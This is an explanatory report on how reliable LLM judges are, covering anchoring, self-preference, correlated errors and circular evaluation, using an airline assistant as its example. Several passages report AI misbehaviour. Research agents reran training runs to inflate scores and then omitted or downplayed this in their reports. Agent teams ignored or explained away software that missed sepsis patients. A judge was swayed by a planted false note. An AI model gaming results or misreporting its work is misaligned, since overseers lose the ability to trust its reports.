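The size of the earlier score may matter less than its presence. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an attempt number and an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference to whether GPT-4.1 gave a 4 or a 5. The attempt number always appeared with the earlier score, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't test whether a high earlier score would make a judge too lenient.

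A real earlier score would carry some information, unlike the random ones in this test. But it applies to the old draft, and a judge that marks the new draft down because of that earlier score may reject a revision that fixed the problem.

Earlier labels also affected decisions about real messages. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a compliance system that human reviewers had labelled. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when it didn't see the wrong label, and 11.3% when it did. On the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

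Warning the judge to ignore the history removed the average loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. The warning did not help on a separate summary-scoring task, where asking for step-by-step analysis made the effect larger. The airline can avoid the problem by leaving earlier scores out of the judge's context.

A judge that gathers its own evidence may still be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that used software tools to check whether an agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but failed the agent after reading a false note from a supposed expert. Its score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

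### Explanations that omit the cue

Many judges give a reason for their verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could spot a bias by reading that reason, using six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. For 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, they added a false label to each item in the pair, asked for a verdict and a short reason, then swapped the labels and asked again.

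In one version, the labels dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950. Swapping them made a 71-percentage-point difference to how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story. The net change always favoured the "new" label, yet none of the model's explanations mentioned the date. When GPT-4o judged factual answers, the difference was 30 points, and its explanations didn't mention the date either. Labels describing authors as educated or uneducated also had large effects. They changed Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points, and 13% of its explanations mentioned them.

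A mention does not prove that a label affected the verdict either. When judging factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations but showed almost no preference for either group. Gender labels had little effect on any model, and none mentioned them. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, explained that popularity is not accuracy, and chose the better answer.

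To find out whether a cue affects a judge, the airline therefore has to change the cue and compare the verdicts. The explanations can still help staff find a factual mistake in a particular verdict.

### Swapping answers and using panels

The most reliable remedy for position bias is to ask for the comparison in both orders and average the results. With a decision model, averaging the two probabilities gives both answers the same benefit from position. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points and doubled the cost. It makes verdicts fairer but not much more accurate, and it doesn't help when the model is judging a single draft.

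A panel of judges can reduce the effect of any one judge's biases, which can be quite specific. For example, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that two of six judges marked down answers from models that generate text the same way they do. But having every judge on the panel grade every answer is expensive.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) proposed rotating the judges instead. They had five models answer MT-Bench's questions and grade all the answers. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. They then compared four ways of spending five judge calls per question. The formulas give the random variation in a model's average score, excluding variation between questions. *G* is the variance between a model's answers to the same question, *J* is the variance between judges' average leniency, *R* is the remaining noise, *n* is the number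 of questions, *B* is the number of judge calls per question, and *K* is the number of judges on the panel.

| Method | Variance | Winner differs from the full panel's |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | J + (G + R) / (nB) | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | (G + J + R) / (nB) | 32.8% |
| All five judges for one answer | (KG + R) / (nB) | 27.2% |
| Five judges in rotation, one per answer | (G + R) / (nB) | 20.0% |

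With one judge, adding questions doesn't change *J*. Rotating the judges removes *J* because each judge grades an equal share of the answers, so lenient and strict judges balance out. For the same number of judge calls, rotation also samples five answers per question, while having the whole panel grade each answer samples only one.

The last column measures agreement with the panel's own ranking, which may be wrong. Rotating the judges cannot remove a bias they all share, and current judges seem to share several. When a decision model in Lukassen and colleagues' study changed its verdict on a prompt, a 2026 language model also changed its verdict 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the decision model did not. For tone, the figures were 75% and 12%, so a mixed panel would probably still reject many good answers written in an emotional tone.

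### Rubrics and checks by hand

Rankings were steadier on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health sessions with a rubric that lists the qualities to assess, such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Four of Zhu and colleagues' five judges ranked the models identically, and a single judge's winner differed from the panel's only 20% of the time. The rubric may partly explain this, but each session also had ten turns, which averages out some of the random variation in a model's replies.

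Splitting a verdict into general criteria did not make the decision models more resistant to cues. Lukassen and colleagues asked separate questions about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, then averaged the answers. Cues changed 11.3% of these verdicts, compared with 10.9% for a single question. An emotional tone lowered an answer's rating on all six criteria, including accuracy. The airline might do better with a narrower question, such as whether the sum in the draft matches the fare rule, but these experiments didn't test that.

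None of these remedies shows whether the judge is right about the airline's own drafts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) treats human ratings as an important reference for validating automated judges. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, testing both orders, repeating each prompt at least three times and using at least two kinds of benchmark. For the airline, the most useful addition is to have staff grade a random sample of its drafts without seeing the judge's scores.

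The sample has to include drafts that passed. In the earlier example, 8 of the 96 drafts that passed were bad, so staff who checked 60 of those 96 at random would find about five bad ones. If they checked only the four rejected drafts, they would find that two were good and learn nothing about the bad drafts that had reached passengers.

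## Can a model judge its own work?

The airline's assistant drafts a reply and then checks it, often with the same model. The check may require three abilities: ranking its own answer fairly against others, estimating how likely the answer is to be right, and finding and fixing mistakes. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might correctly estimate that one in five of its refund replies contains an error and still miss the error in the reply it is checking.

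### Preferring its own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used news summaries to show that models could recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it to other models' writing. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger its preference.

But a model may also choose its own answer because that answer is better. If a strong model wrote the better summary in 80% of pairs, a fair judge would pick its summary 80% of the time. If the model judged those pairs itself and made the same choices, a simple count of how often it picked its own summaries would make it look biased.

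To separate merit from bias, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged equal pairs in both orders, and an answer counted as chosen only if it won both times. The measure was

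bias = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer − share in which it chose a given answer when neither was its own

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them in 74.1% of pairs compared with a baseline of 43.4% (a bias of 0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own answers least, choosing them in 19.3% of pairs compared with a baseline of 42.2% (a bias of −0.229). Models that wrote better answers were not reliably fairer judges.

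The method doesn't fully isolate self-preference. Its baseline adjusts for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but a judge that rates long answers higher and also writes them would still appear to favour its own answers. The definition of equal quality also depends on two other models, although human experts agreed with it on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different models ranked the same answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. The table compares the average rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven gave them. The first two columns are derived from the study's win rates.

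| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the other judges | Places in its own favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

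All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges also ranked it highest, so most of that preference was deserved. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges ranked them in the middle. Excluding self-rankings would move Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5.

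Absolute scores can hide a model's preference for its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. This can happen when a judge is strict with all answers but stricter with those from other models.

The study can't show which judges were right, because the doctors reviewing the answers have not finished. If GPT-5.6 Sol detected real merits in its own answers that the other judges missed, the measure would count that as bias.

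### Writing style and authorship labels

The judges in the medical study didn't see any names, so something in the answers must have caused the preference. Part of the cause may be that models recognise their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked nine open models which outputs were their own, and found stronger self-preference for the outputs the models recognised. The difference was especially clear on programming tasks, even though the judges had a fixed rubric for what to assess.

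*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor their own work when writing style is not a factor. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Most models gave their own selections higher raw scores. This preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

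The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points over the "other" label, regardless of the selection's true source. In a further test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

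In the medical study, by contrast, revealing model names slightly weakened self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. Both results can be right, because a model's name affects self-preference only if the judge connects that name with itself, whereas telling the judge that the work is "your own" leaves no doubt. The medical judges also ranked eight answers side by side, while Chae and colleagues had judges score one selection at a time, as the airline's check does.

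The airline can start a new conversation and ask the model to check "this draft" instead of "your draft", so that the draft isn't labelled as the model's own. This takes almost no effort, but the model may still be biased towards its own style.

### Judges from the same family

Using a different model doesn't remove the preference if both models come from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 9,312 judgments by older models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, none of which judged its own text.

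The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16.0 percentage points and Yi had almost none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so the measure mixed bias with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the family being judged fixed:

lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

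Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. In both cases, support was 7.6 points higher from the family's own judge, and the average difference across all four families was 6.7 points.

Familiar wording probably explains part of the family effect. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of text from their own model family. Accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. Adding human quality ratings to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

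In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each model's rankings of its own answers. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that all 12 image-reading models they tested also favoured their own captions, and that some favoured captions from related models.

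### Estimating the chance of being right

A model's stated confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score measures the error in these estimates:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 90% adds 0.01 to the total if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

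ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

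Confidence can be much less accurate on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09. Selection explains some of the overconfidence, because the problems a model rates highly will include many that it has overrated.

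The forecasts were still useful for choosing which conjectures to try first. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. A mathematician who had time for only 17 attempts would therefore do better to follow the model's ranking than to choose at random, but should not expect to succeed as often as the model predicted.

The confidence that small models state often doesn't help separate their right answers from their wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence provides. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an internal signal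 that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence the model stated. Reading that signal requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

The airline could collect a few hundred drafts that staff have graded and compare the grades with the model's stated confidence. If low-confidence drafts contain more errors, staff can check the low-confidence drafts first, even if the stated percentages are wrong.

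### Approving its own mistakes

How well a model can catch its own mistake depends on what caused the mistake. If a draft adds €40 and €25 to get €75, the model may notice when it repeats the sum. But suppose the draft gives a refund deadline of 3 days because the model learned another airline's rule during training. When the model checks the deadline, it relies on the same wrong rule, so the draft seems correct.

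Suppose 10% of the airline's drafts contain an error and the checker misses a fifth of them. Then 2% of all drafts go out with an error. If half the errors come from false information that the checker shares, and it misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, the share rises to 6%.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a judge had written the worse of two answers and measured how strongly it favoured that answer over the better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the judge still favoured the poor answer, self-preference could not be the reason.

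The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Three other models decided which answer to each request was better. Each figure is the average probability of a vote for the worse answer. The middle column comes from subtracting the reported difference.

| Judge's size in parameters | Own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
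| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing, so they often chose their own poor answers by chance rather than from self-preference. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a higher share of those mistakes came from self-preference.

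Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments, and about half of the apparent cases of self-preference lost statistical significance after this comparison. Chae and colleagues cite the study as attributing almost 90% of self-preference to uncertain judges, but its abstract and introduction define that figure differently, so the count of significant results is safer to rely on. The tests used older models and asked them to choose between answers, which is easier than finding an error in a single draft.

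### Rereading and outside evidence

Repeating the work can help when the model is capable of getting it right, as it did for gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics in the routing study by Yang, Jiang and colleagues. But rereading an answer about a private refund deadline gives a model no new information to correct it with.

An outside check adds information that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. A program can run code against tests, recalculate a refund or look up a date in the fare rules, and the result is the same whichever model wrote the answer. By contrast, Pombal, Rei and Martins found self-preference when models judged code against a rubric.

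Khaitan and colleagues used Lean, a proof checker, to verify GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's results. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. It is therefore far more reliable than a model's confidence, but it checks only the statement it is given. The model had exploited missing conditions in two other questions to give answers that were correct for the questions as written. One question allowed a variable to equal zero, so its equation imposed no constraint. The researchers did not count either answer as resolving a conjecture.

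To catch such mismatches, one model translated each Lean statement back into English and another compared it with the original. The comparison found errors in earlier drafts, including a missing part of a theorem. For some of the harder results, the researchers also had to assume geometric facts because Lean's library did not yet contain the necessary theory. Similarly, a calculator can confirm that the airline's refund follows from the March rule, but not that the rule applies to a February ticket.

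### Reports that overstate results

Even a model that can detect a weakness in its work may not report it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. With an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's did not improve performance.

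Both models overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten independent runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also barely acknowledged the earlier methods on which they had based their own.

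According to the models' working notes, the reruns would falsely raise the scores, so this was more than a failure to detect errors. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, asking the same model whether its report is accurate would be a weak safeguard. A person could instead set the number of runs in advance and repeat the final test independently.

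Poor judgement can also affect research when scores aren't inflated. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering but misjudged what would count as publishable research, and the original authors rejected both results.

### Using a different model as judge

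Using a second model as the judge stops the writer from judging its own work, and choosing one from another family also avoids a judge's preference for its own family. A mixed panel can help further. Koyama and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced their preferences for particular models while maintaining performance. However, the choice of panel members can matter a great deal. Awuni and colleagues found that changing them altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced between families.

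An independent judge also needs to be capable. In the Qwen2.5 tests, the judge with 32 billion parameters gave its own answers a 22.3% chance of winning when they were worse than the competing answers, while the smallest judge gave other models' worse answers a 50.0% chance. The questions differed between judges, but the gap suggests a strong model can sometimes judge its own work better than a weak independent model could.

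When it isn't practical to use a different judge, changing the question may reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference in four strongly biased models by an average of 31.5%. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much smaller, on average, for the other three. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

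Neither remedy gives the checker a fact it lacks. A capable model from another family could still approve the wrong refund deadline if it had learned the same wrong rule, or if both models had read the same false help page. The airline should therefore give the checker the official February rule and use ordinary software to calculate the refund.

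## What happens when one role's output feeds another?

Suppose that in the airline's assistant, routing is right for 95% of messages, retrieval for 85% and writing for 95%. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the reply, the share of good replies is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Nearly a quarter of replies are bad, although no component fails more than 15% of the time. If no message had more than one error, 75% of replies would be good. If routing and writing failed only on messages where retrieval had also failed, 85% would be good. Retrieval is the best component to improve first, because raising its success rate to 95% would make 86% of replies good, while perfect writing would make only 81% good.

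The judge then checks the replies and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The table compares a judge that catches 70% of bad replies with one that shares the writer's blind spots and catches 40%.

| Per 1,000 messages | Catches 70% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed | 729 | 729 |
| Bad replies passed | 70 | 140 |
| Share of all replies passed | 80% | 87% |
| Share of passed replies that are bad | 9% | 16% |

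If the airline tracks only the pass rate, switching to the worse judge looks like a seven-point improvement, even though twice as many passengers get a bad reply.

A judge can miss the same things as the writer because both read the same documents. Of the 233 bad replies, 150 involve a retrieval failure, and a judge that sees only the retrieved passages may be unable to tell that the February rule is missing. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that what a judge was shown mattered more than which of three judges they used, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. They also had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to respect. The system ended up worse than it started on question answering and instruction following, and on instruction following the loss grew with every round.

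Revising rejected replies can increase the share of bad replies sent, even with the better judge. Suppose the assistant rewords its 201 rejected replies without searching again, so the bad ones stay bad, and the judge's second verdict doesn't depend on its first. The judge then passes another 49 bad replies, and the share of bad replies among those sent rises from 9% to 13%. A rejected reply should therefore trigger a new search or go to a person.

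### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a judge from another company may miss errors in the output it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

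When one model grades another, mistakes they share distort the grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistakes. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the grading model got wrong.

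Errors that models share can also affect people who deal with several organisations. In a hiring simulation, each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

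Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims are accepted by both. If the correlation is 0.36, that share rises to 4.2%.

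Those correlations are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations, and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In the example, a correlation of 0.26 would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the judge from the other family were slightly weaker and accepted 15% of false claims, shared errors would rise to 4.3%. The measured benefit was also small and inconsistent. With one kind of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another kind, pairs from different families did slightly worse. A judge's accuracy should therefore count for more than who made it.

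The airline can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "the refund deadline has passed" and "the refund deadline has not passed". Only one of the statements can be true, so if both models accept the pair, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

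Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts *k* judges with an average error correlation of *φ* into an equivalent number of independent votes:

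n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different model families, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation.

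Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. A mixed panel can reduce the effect of one judge's preference for its own model family, but the panel's unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

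Shared failures also limit routers and cascades, because a system that selects one model's answer can't be right when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. An earlier estimate, based on correlations between pairs of models, was only 2.1%. However, 17 problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

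### Judge errors in a router's training data

Developers train routers on past requests labelled with the cheapest model that answers each one well, and those labels often come from a judge. Garg and Sagtani (2026) examined what happens when the judge is wrong in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*. They ran four Gemma 4 models, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, on 51,689 questions. One of the four also judged the answers, scoring each 0, 1 or 2. They labelled each question with the smallest model that scored 2. No model scored 2 on 17.0% of the questions, which a developer would normally treat as unsolvable.

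Two of the six question sets had answer keys, which gave a very different picture of how much a router could gain by escalating.

| Share of answers correct | General knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, according to the judge | 42.4% | 38.1% |
| Smallest model, according to the key | 53.2% | 42.9% |
| Largest model, according to the judge | 58.3% | 88.8% |
| Largest model, according to the key | 82.1% | 83.3% |
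| Gain from escalating, according to the judge | 15.9 points | 50.7 points |
| Gain from escalating, according to the key | 28.9 points | 40.4 points |

In medicine, the judge gave full marks to some confident, well-organised explanations that ended in the wrong answer. In general knowledge, it often withheld full marks from answers with the right option. One reason was a limit on answer length, which cut off 65% of general-knowledge answers and 57% of medical ones. The judge usually gave unfinished answers a 0 or 1, even if the model had already identified the right option. The answer key is also an imperfect check, because the comparison leaves out answers from which software could not extract a letter, including 12.4% of the smallest model's general-knowledge answers.

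The share of truly unsolvable questions is uncertain. The judge's verdicts put it at 3.0% in medicine, while Garg and Sagtani estimate 16.7% from the answer key. Their estimate may be too high, because it equals the largest model's error rate and a smaller model may have solved some of the questions the largest one missed. DeepSeek V3, a model from another family, also attempted general-knowledge questions that all four Gemma models had failed, and it solved 46.7% of those it attempted.

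Garg and Sagtani then trained three routers on 12,000 general requests, 79.3% of which had the smallest model as their label. All three learned to send almost every request to that model, and so matched the label on about 79% of new requests. A router trained on random numbers instead of features of the request did equally well. Lai and colleagues found a collapse in the opposite direction, onto GPT-4. Sending almost everything to the smallest model did the most harm on medical questions, where that model was much weaker. When asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed, it answered "Rickets", which is the disease the supplement prevents.

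Imbalanced labels caused the collapse. A judge can worsen an imbalance by wrongly denying larger models credit for correct answers, but the routers' training requests had no answer key, so the judge's contribution is unknown. Giving rare labels more weight reduced overall accuracy to 41.6%, but the router then recognised 9% to 55% of the requests that needed each larger model. Garg and Sagtani also recommend checking labels against known answers where they exist, and setting length limits that cut off fewer than 5% of answers.

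### Circular evaluation

A model can influence a system's output and then judge it. Suppose the airline uses one model both to rerank fare rules and to grade the results. If the model mistakes the March rule for the relevant one, it puts that rule first and then marks the search as a success.

The computer scientist Laura Dietz argues that this problem is spreading through research on search and retrieval-augmented generation. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes a "co-adaptation spiral":

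1. Researchers find that a judge ranks existing systems much as people do, and start to rely on it.
2. Developers use similar judges inside their systems, to rerank documents or filter training data. People confirm that the systems improve.
3. The judge now grades systems that share its preferences, so its scores partly measure their likeness to itself.
4. Worse systems can reach the top of the rankings, which encourages others to copy them.

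The essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates the circularity with BM25, the word-matching formula. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score even if those results were poor.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on systems entered in TREC RAG 2024, a public research competition. Researchers reordered the systems' documents using an LLM judge's relevance labels, then had the same judge evaluate the systems. The judge's scores for the altered systems were biased, especially among the top performers. In earlier comparisons, the judge's ranking of systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Once the systems used the judge's labels, tau fell to 0.63 overall and 0.38 among the top ten. If there are no ties, the judge and people disagreed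 about which of two systems was better in about 5.5% of pairs in the earlier comparisons, 18.5% after the reordering, and 31% among the top ten. The reordering still improved several systems by human standards, so using a judge as a component can be worthwhile even though it makes the judge's scores less trustworthy.

Balog and colleagues found that language models acting as judges significantly favour rankings produced by language models. In an extreme case, Dietz and colleagues gave a system the judge's prompts and criteria, and it got near-perfect scores. They do not regard the gains as real.

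Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a judge. It should be independent of the system it grades. It should answer specific questions instead of giving one overall score. Its criteria should come from people and be hard for a model to guess. People should recheck the judge whenever the systems change.

Dietz argues that hidden criteria, varied prompts and panels of judges offer only temporary protection, because developers can build the same features into their systems. Only new human judgements stay independent of the systems being evaluated, since developers already train models on people's past votes. The practical safeguard is therefore to collect fresh human assessments of the current system. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) also proposes tests to measure the harmful effects of using model judges, and a collaborative way to build reusable test collections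 that include model judgements.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that having people review a judge's proposed verdicts does not work. It proposes instead that experts decide what information matters and the model only check whether it appears. The airline's staff could require a refund reply to state the correct sum, the deadline and how to claim. The judge would then no longer decide what makes a reply good, though it could still misread one.

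### Teams that leave checking to someone else

Each agent in a team may do its own part well while none checks the combined work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. One copy acted as project manager and divided the work among the other eight, which acted as programmers.

One task was to write software to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the minimum for the safety goal, cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

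Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable Claude model tested), 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending 50 news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how safely the model acts alone, or from how a team did on another task.

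Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data and to notice that it missed patients. When teams did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem, and agents sometimes explained it away or left it to others. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. This drop may overstate the effect of these behaviours, because the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome. The explanation was also weaker for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

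Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. The specification alone increased testing only a little, but it apparently made the programmers more cautious.

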